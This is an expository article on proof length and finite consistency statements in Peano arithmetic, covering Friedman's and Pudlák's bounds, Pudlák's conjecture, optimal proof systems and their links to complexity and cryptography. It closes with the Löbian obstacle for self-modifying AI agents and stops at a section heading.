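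The argument follows Gödel's but also tracks the length of every proof. By condition D1, if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. We now need a bound on the length of this second proof. Let h(m) be a number of symbols that suffices for PA to prove □_m A whenever A has a proof of at most m symbols. The second proof shows that each line of the first is an axiom or follows by a rule. With binary numerals and an efficient coding of texts, h(m) is at most a polynomial in m. Friedman took it to be m².

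The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A with PA ⊢ A ↔ ¬□_m A. A is the googolplex sentence with m in place of the googolplex. The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose □_m A.
2. Then □_m A itself has a proof of at most h(m) symbols.
3. PA also proves ¬□_m A in slightly more than m symbols. It takes the proof of A and adds the short proof of A → ¬□_m A.
4. Together these two proofs give a contradiction of at most n symbols, where n is slightly more than h(m) + m.
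5. So Con_PA(n) implies ¬□_m A, and therefore A.

The length of this argument grows only like a fixed power of the number of digits of m, because step 2 uses a general fact about h that PA can prove once for all m. But every proof of A has more than m symbols, as with the googolplex sentence. If Con_PA(n) had a proof with far fewer than m symbols, we could append the five steps and get a proof of A with fewer than m symbols, which is impossible. So every proof of Con_PA(n) has at least about m symbols.

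If h(m) is m² and m is a million, then n is about a trillion, so proving that PA has no contradiction of up to a trillion symbols takes at least about a million symbols. Friedman's manuscript applied h twice and so gave only the fourth root of n, which is a thousand in this example. The version above, from Friedman's *Goedel's Second* (2017), applies h once and gives the square root. He now expects h(m) to be much closer to m than to m², perhaps m times a logarithmic factor, and credits Pudlák with working this out.

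Pudlák states the theorem for every consistent theory, not just PA, that extends S¹₂ and whose axioms can be recognised in polynomial time. ε may depend on the theory. With more work, one can replace S¹₂ with Robinson arithmetic (Q).

Gödel's second theorem follows from this bound, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If a theory T proved its own consistency, it could prove Con_T(n) by substituting the numeral for n into ∀x Con_T(x). The length of this proof would grow only with the number of digits of n, which is 40 in binary for a trillion, and for large n that is less than the n^ε that the bound requires. Pudlák calls this a roundabout way to prove Gödel's theorem, but he also used such estimates to prove a new result about S₂, the union of Buss's theories S¹₂, S²₂ and so on. He showed that S₂ cannot prove even that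 S¹₂ is free of contradictions when its proofs use only bounded formulas. Logicians had hoped that S₂ could prove this, which would have separated the two theories.

The bound also strengthens Gödel's theorem by showing that, for any cut in T, however small, T cannot prove that no number in the cut is the length of a contradiction. T can prove that a particular n is in the cut with about (log n)² symbols, by doubling instead of counting. If T could also prove that no number in the cut is the length of a contradiction, it could prove Con_T(n) in about (log n)² symbols, which is fewer than the bound allows for large n.

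### Partial truth definitions

PA can prove finite consistency without the search through all texts by using a definition of truth, as second-order arithmetic does when it proves that PA is consistent. The full argument does not work in PA, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, so a truth definition for those formulas is enough.

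Call the depth of a formula the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. Let Tr₀ define truth for equations between terms without variables, which PA can evaluate. Each further formula Tr_d+1 builds on the previous one:

- ¬A is true if A is not true.
- A → B is true if A is not true or B is true.
- ∀x A(x) is true if A(a) is true for every number a.

Written this way, Tr_d+1 contains Tr_d four times, so Tr₁₀₀ would contain Tr₀ 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) times. Robert Solovay found a way to mention the previous formula only once. To state that A and B are both true, for example, one can write "for every z, if z is A or z is B, then z is true". To handle cases where one sentence has to be true and another false, Solovay defined the relation "z has truth value v", where v can be true or false, so that a single mention covers every case. Each level then adds roughly a fixed number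 of symbols. The same method keeps the formulas for shortened cuts from doubling at every level.

For every sentence φ of depth at most n, PA has a polynomial-length proof of Tr_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Pudlák derives the finite consistency statement from this.

1. PA proves that every axiom of depth at most n is true in the sense of Tr_n. For the induction scheme, one application of induction to the property "φ(x) is true", with φ as a variable, covers all the instances.
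2. PA proves that the rules preserve truth. If A and A → B are true, for instance, then B is true by the clause for implication.
3. It follows that if every line is true in all proofs of at most x symbols, the same holds for x + 1.
4. Applying step 3 for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n shows that every line is true in every proof of at most n symbols.
5. PA proves that 0 = S0 is not true. So no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = S0, which is Con_PA(n).

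Each step has polynomial length and line 4 has about n steps, so the whole proof has polynomial length. In PA, an induction could replace line 4, but going up one number at a time also works in theories that lack induction for formulas as complex as Tr_n.

This second case matters because Pudlák's basic theorem concerns theories with finitely many axioms. These theories must also be sequential, meaning roughly that they can code any finite sequence of their objects as a single object and extend the sequence by one more object. Pudlák also proved a polynomial bound for certain theories with axiom schemes, including PA and ZF set theory.

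### The bounds of 1987

In a second paper, in 1987, Pudlák brought the two bounds close together. He proved a lower bound of a constant times n/(log n)² for proofs that may use J. Barkley Rosser's C-rule. This rule allows a step from ∃x φ(x) to φ(c), where c is a new name, much as mathematicians write "let c be such a number". It seems to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák could not prove that it does.

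For sequential theories with finitely many axioms, the upper bound became a constant times n. The 2016 survey states this bound for proofs with the C-rule, while Pudlák's 1998 chapter states it without mentioning the rule. Neither states a linear bound for PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

The linear bound depends on limiting the depth of formulas. The truth definition for depth d takes on the order of d² symbols. Pudlák also shows that any n-symbol proof of a contradiction can be rearranged so that its formulas have depth at most about √n, so the truth definition takes about (√n)² = n symbols. Finally, a shortened cut replaces the count from 0 to n, which makes that part of the proof much shorter than n symbols.

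The table compares the bounds for n = 10¹², without constant factors. The powers of n in the second and third rows are for h(m) = m².

| Bound | Formula | For n = one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: writing the numeral for n | log₂ n | 40 |
| Lower: Friedman, 1979 | n^(1/4) | 1,000 |
| Lower: Friedman's later argument | n^(1/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Lower: Pudlák, 1987 | n/(log₂ n)² | about 630 million |
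| Upper: Pudlák, 1987 | n | one trillion |
| Upper: search through all texts | 16ⁿ | a number of about 1.2 trillion digits |

No one has worked out exact figures for a formal system that mathematicians might use. Friedman tried in 1979 and still considers this important future research. He points out that the details of the formal system, which make no difference to Gödel's theorem, are of "paramount importance" to the finite version.

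Much less is known when proof length is measured in lines instead of symbols. Buss notes that PA can also prove, in polynomial length, that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n lines, although infinitely many proofs have n lines. He lists as an open problem how many lines PA needs to prove this. The answer can depend on the axioms, since a few lines may be enough if every true equation of the form n + m = k or n × m = k is added as an axiom.

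### Bounded reflection, one proof for each n

Nothing in the truth argument is special to contradictions. Replace 0 = S0 with any sentence φ of at most n symbols and suppose □_n φ. By line 4, every line of the proof is true, so Tr_n(⌜φ⌝) holds. By the equivalence Tr_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, so does φ. PA therefore proves

□_n φ → φ

at a length polynomial in n. If φ has more than n symbols, the implication is easy, because a proof of φ contains φ and so cannot fit into n symbols.

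The earlier proof of bounded reflection by exhaustive search was exponentially long. With the new one, a reasoner that reads only proofs of at most n symbols could justify trusting them by a proof whose length is polynomial in n. The new proof can't be made very much shorter, since for φ = ⊥ the implication is equivalent to Con_PA(n), and Friedman's bound applies.

PA has a separate proof of □_n φ → φ for each n. The proof for n = 1,000 uses the truth definition Tr₁₀₀₀, which does not apply to deeper formulas, so the proof for n = 1,001 needs a longer truth definition. PA can prove that this construction works for every n, so it proves ∀n □(□_n φ → φ). It does not follow that PA proves ∀n (□_n φ → φ). Every proof has some length, so this formula is equivalent to □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if it proves φ.

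Pudlák also formulates a version that covers many sentences at once. For each n, a single sentence expresses that whenever an NP formula applied to particular numbers has a proof of at most n symbols, it is true of those numbers. The formula and the numbers must be at most n digits long.

### Speedup from a consistency axiom

Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom gives every finite consistency statement a short proof. The axiom is ∀x Con_PA(x), and substituting the numeral for n gives Con_PA(n). The proof consists of a fixed part and a few copies of the numeral, which has 40 binary digits when n is a trillion.

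To get a larger gap, let n be the value of the tower function at m. Even the binary numeral for n is too long to write, so the sentence describes n instead: "there is a y that is the value of the tower function at m, and Con_PA(y)". A single proof in PA shows that the tower function has a value at every m. With the new axiom, the length of the proof of the sentence therefore grows only with the number of digits of m. Pudlák shows that without the axiom, the proof has at least n^δ symbols, for some fixed δ > 0.

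At m = 5, the numeral for m has three binary digits, while n has 19,729 decimal digits. If δ were 1/2, every PA proof would have at least 2³²⁷⁶⁸ symbols, a 9,865-digit number. Even if δ were 1/100, it would have more than 2⁶⁵⁵ symbols, a 198-digit number. At m = 6, the numeral for m still has three binary digits, but n is 2 raised to the power of its value at m = 5.

Any computable function that PA proves total can replace the tower function, provided PA can verify its particular values with short proofs. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem gives a larger speedup, but only for disjunctions that contain the new axiom, whereas the sentences with long proofs here are explicit statements about PA.

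### Set theory with classes

Gödel–Bernays set theory, or GB, adds variables for classes, such as the class of all sets, to ZF set theory with the axiom of choice. The two theories prove exactly the same sentences about sets, so GB cannot prove that ZF is consistent, and such a proof cannot be the source of GB's speedup over ZF.

It comes from a cut. Solovay showed that GB has a cut I for which it proves

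∀x (I(x) → Con_ZF(x)).

The idea is to build a kind of model of ZF inside GB and define truth for it. The definition quantifies over classes, and GB has no induction for such formulas, so it can't prove that every line of every ZF proof is true. It can prove that if ZF has no contradiction of length x, then ZF has none of length x + 1, which is all a cut requires.

GB can then shorten the cut repeatedly and prove that I contains t, the value of the tower function at n. Pudlák shows that GB can prove Con_ZF(t) in about n² symbols, while a ZF proof needs at least t^ε symbols. If a GB proof has L symbols, the length of the shortest ZF proof of the same statement can therefore be a tower of √L twos, up to a constant factor in the height. For L = 10,000, the height is on the order of 100. Solovay proved in 1990 that the gap is never larger than this, again up to a constant factor in the height.

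### Does a theory's own proof give any reassurance?

If PA had a contradiction of 10,000 symbols, it would prove every sentence, including Con_PA(10¹²), with a proof only slightly longer than that. A PA proof of Con_PA(10¹²) therefore gives someone who doubts PA no reason to trust it. Friedman's lower bound holds only for consistent theories, so one could construct a contradiction in PA from a proof shorter than the bound. Pudlák calls a consistency proof useless if it is in a theory whose consistency we don't already believe. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, makes the same point about consistency with no limit on proof length, and adds that every consistency proof has to assume something.

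The logician Sergei Artemov gives more weight to the proofs for particular lengths. In *Forward*, posted to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Artemov (2019) argued that ¬□⊥ is the wrong way to express PA's consistency when the question is what PA can prove. It fails only in nonstandard models, where the "proof" of a contradiction corresponds to no text. He compared calling PA's consistency unprovable on these grounds to calling "x² + 1 has no real root" unprovable because the complex number i is a root. He proposed expressing consistency as a scheme, with one sentence for each PA derivation stating that it does not prove 0 = 1. He pointed out that induction in PA is also a scheme, and nobody demands a single sentence for it. PA proves every sentence in the consistency scheme, and Artemov concluded that this revives David Hilbert's programme of proving the consistency of mathematics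 by elementary reasoning about finite strings.

Three days earlier, responding to a paper of Artemov's, Chow (2019) had objected in *Forward* that logicians had long known such results. For example, ZF proves of any finite set of its axioms that the set has a model. In April, Chow (2019) raised another objection in *Provability of Consistency*, using Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). If the conjecture is true, a small calculation proves each case. If proving each case were enough to prove the conjecture, any proof of it, however abstract, would imply that it can be proved by elementary means.

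Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, denied that his view has this consequence. He accepts the construction with partial truth definitions, but not every argument that all the cases are provable. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, explicitly requires a consistency proof in Hilbert's sense to include an operation that turns each derivation D into a proof that D contains no contradiction, and a proof that this operation always works. This answers the Goldbach objection, since checking cases one by one comes with no elementary proof that every case will succeed. It does not help someone who doubts PA, because the operation yields a PA proof that D contains no contradiction, and we still have to trust PA to conclude that D contains none.

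Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, identified something else the scheme leaves out. Hilbert wanted to know that if PA proves ∀x φ(x), where φ can be checked by calculation, then φ holds of every number. This follows from ¬□⊥. If φ failed for some y, PA could verify the failure by calculation and would contradict itself. The scheme does not support this argument within PA, because y might be nonstandard, and the verification would then have nonstandard length.

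A finite version of the argument works if the size of y is limited. Suppose PA proves ∀x φ(x) in 5,000 symbols and, for any y of at most 100 digits where φ(y) fails, can prove ¬φ(y) in a million symbols. If φ failed for such a y, combining the two proofs would give a contradiction of slightly more than 1,005,000 symbols. The finite consistency statement for that length therefore implies that φ holds for every number of at most 100 digits.

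But the guarantee is only as reliable as the theory that proves the finite consistency statement. In 2018 the same mailing list discussed how one might convince Edward Nelson, who had rejected even theories much weaker than PA, that PA is consistent. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (katzmik, 2018) quotes a message in which Timothy Chow asked about the length of the shortest proof that PA has no contradiction of fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. He wasn't sure that PA itself could prove this in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Pudlák's 1987 lower bound, ignoring its constant factor, is about 2⁹⁸⁰ for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody could write out the proof even in PA.

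Chow learned of these results from Friedman. In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (2018), he judged the polynomial upper bound "perhaps philosophically not so interesting", since anyone who finds PA's proofs convincing presumably already accepts that PA is consistent. A sceptic needs to know how long the proof would be in a weaker theory, and Chow noted that for this there are only conjectures. If they are right, any proof Nelson could accept would be infeasibly long, even if it only ruled out contradictions of up to 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

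## From 1989: short proofs of a stronger theory's consistency

For each n, PA can prove that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, and the length of this proof is polynomial in n. Let PA⁺ be PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". PA can also prove the corresponding statement about PA⁺ for each n, by checking every text of that length or shorter. That proof has exponential length, and nobody has found one of polynomial length. The method of partial truth definitions fails at its first step, because PA would have to prove that every axiom of PA⁺ is true, including the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

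Pudlák raised this problem in 1986 and conjectures that there are no polynomial-length proofs. In the general versions of the conjecture, S and T are consistent theories that extend S¹₂ and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. Pudlák states a weaker and a stronger version:

- For every S there is a T such that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).
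- No polynomial bounds these lengths whenever T proves that S is consistent.

Gödel's theorem implies that no theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories, and the weaker version is a finite counterpart of this. The test case for the stronger version is S plus the axiom "S is consistent". *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) shows that if a true theory S has no polynomial-length proofs for this extension, it has none for any other true extension of S that proves S consistent.

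If R has polynomial-length proofs of S's finite consistency, and S has them for T, then R also has them for T. Suppose T had a contradiction of 1,000 symbols. S could verify it in, say, a million symbols, and could also prove, perhaps in another million, that T has no such contradiction. S would then have a contradiction of slightly more than two million symbols, which R can rule out with a proof of polynomial length. So if every theory had short proofs of finite consistency for the theory formed by adding its own consistency statement, it would also have them after any fixed number of such additions.

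### Stronger theories with short consistency proofs

Pavel Hrubeš proved that a sequential theory S with finitely many axioms has short proofs of the finite consistency of some stronger theories. Given any consistent extension T of S, he constructed a true sentence φ that T does not prove, although S proves Con_{S+φ}(n) in polynomially many symbols.

The sentence φ expresses that whenever T has a proof of φ with m symbols, S has a proof of ¬φ with at most 2ᵐ symbols. Count symbols as binary digits, and reason in S:

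1. Suppose S has a proof of ¬φ with at most n symbols.
2. No text of fewer than log₂ n symbols is a T-proof of φ. For n = one million, such a text has at most 19 digits, so S can check all of them, about half a million texts, one by one.
3. So every T-proof of φ has at least log₂ n symbols, which makes 2ᵐ at least n. The proof of ¬φ is short enough to satisfy φ, so φ holds.
4. S can turn this argument into a proof of φ of polynomial length. Together with the proof of ¬φ, it gives a contradiction in S.
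5. S has a polynomial-length proof that it has no contradiction that short. So S has no proof of ¬φ with at most n symbols, which is essentially Con_S+φ(n).

Hrubeš designed φ for this purpose, but Freund and Pakhomov found a natural example. A contradiction in PA would use only finitely many induction axioms, so it would appear in one of the fragments IΣₙ, which restrict induction. PA proves that each particular IΣₙ is consistent, but it cannot prove this for all n at once.

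Let F be a certain computable function that outgrows every function PA can prove to be defined everywhere. F(0) is 1, and F(1) is already larger than the tower function at a googolplex. The *slow consistency* statement, due to Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann, is:

for every x, if F(x) exists, then IΣₓ is consistent.

F(x) exists for every ordinary number x, but PA cannot prove this. In a nonstandard model where F(x) does not exist for some x, slow consistency does not require IΣₓ to be consistent. Henk and Pakhomov recall in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) that PA plus slow consistency is stronger than PA and weaker than PA⁺.

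Freund and Pakhomov proved that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus slow consistency. They first showed in IΣ₁ that, for every x, if F(x) exists, then PA plus slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with at most x symbols. They then showed that, for each n, PA can prove "F(n) exists" with a number of symbols polynomial in n. Their proof adapts Gerhard Gentzen's method for induction along infinite ordinals, a method that closely resembles the shortening of cuts.

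This does not refute Pudlák's conjecture, because PA plus slow consistency does not prove that PA is consistent. The method cannot be extended to refute it either, since the first step is false for ordinary consistency. But the result weakens one reason for believing the conjecture, the expectation that a natural axiom which PA cannot prove will make finite consistency hard for PA. Freund and Pakhomov also obtain short proofs for a stronger axiom, which lets PA prove that a new, faster-growing function is defined everywhere. The conjecture must depend on something specific to ordinary consistency, which is equivalent to a transfinite iteration of slow consistency.

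### Propositional proof systems

The weaker version of the conjecture has an equivalent form in propositional logic. A tautology is a propositional formula that is true for every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. One can check this with a truth table, but a table for 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as a polynomial-time function P whose values are exactly the tautologies. If P(w) = τ, the text w is a proof of τ. A fast program can therefore check proofs, only tautologies have proofs, and every tautology has one. Textbook systems with a few axiom schemes and modus ponens fit this definition. An arithmetical theory T also yields a proof system, in which a proof of τ is a T-proof of the sentence "τ is a tautology".

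A proof system P is optimal if, for every proof system Q, there is a polynomial p such that each tautology with a Q-proof of n symbols has a P-proof of at most p(n) symbols. P is p-optimal if, for every Q, a polynomial-time program can convert Q-proofs into P-proofs of the same tautologies. An optimal system may still need extremely long proofs for some tautologies, as long as no other system's proofs of them are more than polynomially shorter.

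Nobody knows whether an optimal system exists. In *Propositional proof systems, the consistency of first order theories*, Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) could not even rule out that an ordinary textbook system is p-optimal.

### The Krajíček–Pudlák theorem

**Theorem.** An optimal propositional proof system exists if and only if there is a true theory T with finitely many axioms that has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms.

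The polynomial may depend on S, but T must be the same for all S. Suppose first that P is an optimal system.

1. For a consistent theory S and a number n, write a propositional formula τₙ whose variables stand for the binary digits of a text of up to n symbols. The formula expresses that this text does not prove a contradiction in S. Its size is polynomial in n, and it is a tautology because S is consistent.
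2. Some proof system has short proofs of all the formulas τₙ, because a program can recognise them and accept them as axioms.
3. P is optimal, so it also has polynomial-length proofs of them.
4. Let T be basic arithmetic plus the axiom "every formula with a P-proof is a tautology". T can check the P-proof of τₙ by calculation, conclude that τₙ is a tautology, and derive Con_S(n).

Now suppose that T has short proofs of every theory's finite consistency. Then T yields an optimal proof system, in which a proof of τ is a T-proof of "τ is a tautology". To compare this system with another system Q, take a formula τ with a Q-proof of n symbols.

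1. Let S be basic arithmetic plus the axiom "every formula with a Q-proof is a tautology". By checking the Q-proof, S proves that τ is a tautology in polynomially many symbols.
2. If some assignment made τ false, S could verify this by calculation and prove, also in polynomially many symbols, that τ is not a tautology.
3. S would then have a contradiction of at most m symbols, for some m polynomial in n.
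4. T proves Con_S(m) in polynomially many symbols. By carrying out steps 1 to 3 inside T, we get a T-proof of polynomial length that τ is a tautology.

Krajíček and Pudlák also proved a version for algorithms. A p-optimal system exists exactly when there is a theory T such that, for each S, a program can construct T-proofs of Con_S(n) in time polynomial in n. It also exists exactly when some algorithm for recognising tautologies is at most polynomially slower than any other on inputs that are tautologies.

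Krajíček and Pudlák wrote that if a reasonable theory T, such as a fragment of PA, had all these short proofs, and the polynomials were small, "we could realize the Hilbert program in a modified, finitistic sense". One trusted theory could show that any other consistent theory has no contradiction of practical length. They conjectured that no such theory exists.

### What a proof of the conjecture would imply

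A falsifying assignment is a short, checkable proof that a formula is not a tautology, so recognising tautologies is in coNP. If NP = coNP, some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. That system is optimal, so by the Krajíček–Pudlák theorem some theory has short proofs of every Con_S(n). A proof of either general version of Pudlák's conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and also that P ≠ NP, because P = NP implies NP = coNP.

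The conjecture implies the still stronger statement that NE ≠ coNE, which in turn implies NP ≠ coNP. NE is the analogue of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time. The question of whether S has a contradiction of at most n symbols belongs to NE, because the number n has only about log n digits and a contradiction of n symbols is exponentially longer than that. If NE equalled coNE, a "no" answer would also have a checkable proof of length polynomial in n, and a single theory could use such proofs for every S, which would contradict the conjecture.

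This reasoning does not apply to a lower bound for PA alone, because NP = coNP implies only that some theory has the short proofs, not that PA does.

Pudlák believes the conjecture partly because of experience. Allowing more expressive formulas usually makes a proof system stronger, and for some weak systems logicians have proved that it does. There seems to be no limit to how expressive formulas can be, so he expects no limit to the efficiency of proof systems.

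Complexity theorists have also studied which methods could settle the question. Many of their proofs remain valid if every program can consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. In *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, Egidy (2026) constructs an oracle for which optimal systems exist even though the polynomial hierarchy is infinite. This hierarchy extends NP by allowing more alternations of quantifiers. It is widely believed to be infinite, which is a stronger claim than NP ≠ coNP. Methods that work for every oracle therefore cannot prove the conjecture, even if we assume that the hierarchy is infinite.

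### Related conjectures

Pudlák's survey connects the two versions for proof systems, which he calls CONᴺ and CON, with several conjectures about complexity classes. Most of these conjectures state that a class has no *complete* problem, meaning a problem in the class to which every other problem in the class reduces in polynomial time. The last column of the table gives the strongest direct consequences among the statements listed.

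| Conjecture | Statement | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| CONᴺ | No propositional proof system is optimal | CON, NP ≠ coNP |
| CON | No propositional proof system is p-optimal | RFN₁ |
| DisjNP | There is no complete pair of disjoint NP sets | CONᴺ |
| UP | There is no complete problem among those that some NP machine solves with at most one accepting computation per input | CON |
| TFNP | There is no complete problem among search problems that always have a short, checkable solution | RFN₁ |
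| DisjCoNP | There is no complete pair of disjoint coNP sets | TFNP |
| NP ∩ coNP | There is no complete problem in both NP and coNP | RFN₁ |
| RFN₁ | For every S there is a T such that no polynomial-time program constructs S-proofs of T's finite reflection statements | P ≠ NP |

For each n, the finite reflection statement in the last row is the single sentence that expresses bounded reflection for NP formulas.

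DisjNP implies CONᴺ because an optimal proof system would give a complete pair of disjoint sets. Each proof system P gives two sets whose elements consist of a formula and a number m. The first set contains those where the formula has a P-proof of at most m symbols, and the second contains those where some assignment makes the formula false. The sets are disjoint because P proves only tautologies, and if P is optimal, they form a complete pair.

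The TFNP conjecture is also a statement about unprovability. It concerns search problems that always have a solution, and whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as finding a factor of a composite number. If this class had a complete problem, one could add to a theory the axiom that this problem always has a solution. Every other problem in the class would then reduce to one that the theory proves always solvable. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no theory proves enough problems always solvable for every problem in the class to reduce to one of them.

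Pudlák asked whether either of CON and TFNP implies the other, or whether some natural conjecture implies both. Egidy reports that, for all but one pair of the conjectures Pudlák considered, researchers have either proved the implication or found an oracle for which it fails.

Every conjecture in the table implies P ≠ NP, which remains open, so nobody has proved any of them. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (June 2026) still treats the non-existence of optimal proof systems as a hypothesis.

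### Unprovability in cryptography

In July 2025 the computer scientist Rahul Ilango showed that the conjecture, if true, has a use in cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that, say, a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing anything else. Cryptographers define this using a *simulator*, an efficient program that produces equally convincing messages without being given the solution. If such a program exists, the recipient could have generated the messages alone, and so learns nothing from them.

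In 1994 Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren showed that a zero-knowledge proof cannot both consist of a single message and make it impossible to prove a false statement. Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, avoids this limit by replacing the requirement that a simulator exists with the requirement that no short proof rules one out. The construction works as follows, using ZFC set theory as the example.

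1. Choose formulas ψₙ that no assignment satisfies, such that ZFC has no polynomial-length proof of this fact. A fast program must be able to generate them. If no optimal proof system exists, there are such formulas, and they correspond to finite consistency statements for another proof system.
2. To prove that a formula φ has a solution, send a proof of "φ or ψₙ has a solution". Use a kind of cryptographic proof that hides which solution the sender knows.
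3. The recipient checks the proof. Since ψₙ has no solution, φ must have one, so nobody can prove a false statement.
4. If ψₙ did have a solution, a program could use it to create such proofs without knowing a solution to φ. This program would be a simulator.
5. So a proof that no simulator exists would also prove that ψₙ has no solution, and ZFC has no short proof of that.

No simulator exists, but this rarely helps an attacker. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a certain attack must fail if a simulator exists, and suppose the attack succeeds anyway. If a program can check the attack's success in polynomial time, running the attack yields a short ZFC proof that no simulator exists. Step 5 rules out such a proof, so the attack fails. Ilango told Scientific American that an insecure system is "basically secure for all practical purposes" if nobody can prove it insecure.

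The construction needs more than Pudlák's conjecture. The formulas must be hard for every sufficiently large n, and the security of the proofs in step 2 must be provable in ZFC or added to it as an axiom. The recipient can also show the proof to other people, which ordinary interactive zero-knowledge proofs can prevent.

Krajíček (2026), in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*, restates the idea in terms of theories and raises further difficulties. If ZFC represents what the recipient can prove, the recipient must accept without proof that the formulas ψₙ have no solutions. Adding this as an axiom gives a theory that easily proves that no simulator exists, so the guarantee no longer holds for that theory. No one knows how to construct suitable formulas either, even assuming they exist. Ilango gives an explicit candidate for ZFC but only conjectures that it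 works.

Krajíček proposes choosing the hard formulas using a random string that both parties share. Under a different unproved assumption, this gives zero-knowledge proofs in the usual sense, with a real simulator. But the parties then need a trustworthy source for the random string, a requirement that Ilango's construction was designed to avoid.

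## 2013 and 2014: agents with unlimited proof search

A program that acts on another program's proofs needs reflection, the implication from "φ is provable" to φ. In 2013 and 2014, researchers working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research organisation in Berkeley, published two results about such programs. They used Löb's theorem to show first that a program cannot in general approve a successor that reasons as it does, and then that two programs will cooperate. In both results, the programs can search for proofs of any length.

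### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented the first result in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They studied an AI that can rewrite its own code or build a successor, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why they wanted proofs and not only tests. If each modification had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a series of 100 would avoid catastrophe only about 37% of the time. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk.

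Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and let the sentence Safe(b) mean that action b either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. The agent takes an action only after proving it safe. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The parent agent should not have to predict each of the successor's actions, because then the successor could not be any cleverer than its parent. The parent can reason as follows.

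1. The successor's code allows an action b only after the successor has found a PA proof of Safe(b). So if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).
2. The parent needs a stronger conclusion, that if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, the parent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe.

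The problem is worse for harmful actions. If PA proves both that b is unsafe and that □Safe(b) → Safe(b), then it proves that Safe(b) has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that delegation is harder than accepting a single proof, because the first agent has to endorse in advance every judgement the second might make.

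Giving the parent a stronger theory only postpones the difficulty. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses PA, where the sequence ends. Extending the sequence of theories into the infinite ordinals doesn't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its parent. For example, T₁ proves the Paris–Harrington principle, but PA does not.

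### Two partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line forever while keeping every theory at or above a chosen strength. The first reverses the order, so that each theory Tₙ has reflection for the next theory, Tₙ₊₁. The simplest version is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, so reflection for T₁ gives T₀ reflection for itself, which makes T₀ inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

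They therefore attached a condition to each reflection axiom:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ),

where ψ(n) could be, for instance, "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory". If ZF is consistent, PA can verify ψ(n) for each particular n by calculation, so each agent can approve the next. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, and the argument about raising the indices needs exactly that. The price is a false theorem. T₀ can show that if ψ held of every n, the old contradiction would return, so T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

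The second remedy adds to PA a constant κ, an unspecified number, and for each formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → (if this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)).

The axioms are true if κ is 0, because then they assert nothing. If they are true for κ = n, then φ(n) is true whenever the theory proves φ(κ). This makes the axioms true for κ = n + 1, so by induction they are true for any natural number κ. An agent now aims to prove that its plans are safe for κ steps. When a successor proves this of its own plans, the parent can conclude only that they are safe for κ − 1 steps, which is enough because building the successor took one step.

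No agent in this line concludes anything false about set theory, but each proves safety only up to a horizon of unknown length. It is also unclear what it would mean for a real agent to believe something about κ.

The paper also left open what a good criterion would be for agents that act on probabilities and for agents with limited computing power. Yudkowsky thought the unlimited case was still the right place to start, because someone who could not describe how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power would have no hope of writing a practical chess program. A commenter on the announcement replied that so many unrelated AI designs are possible that work on any one will probably be irrelevant.

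Others have changed the logic or questioned the need for reflection. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences, and proposes two that remain consistent. The blog post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle is not a real problem. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research on tiling agents, suggests leaving part of the learning algorithm fixed so that the AI would never need to approve changes to it.

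### Programs that read each other's code

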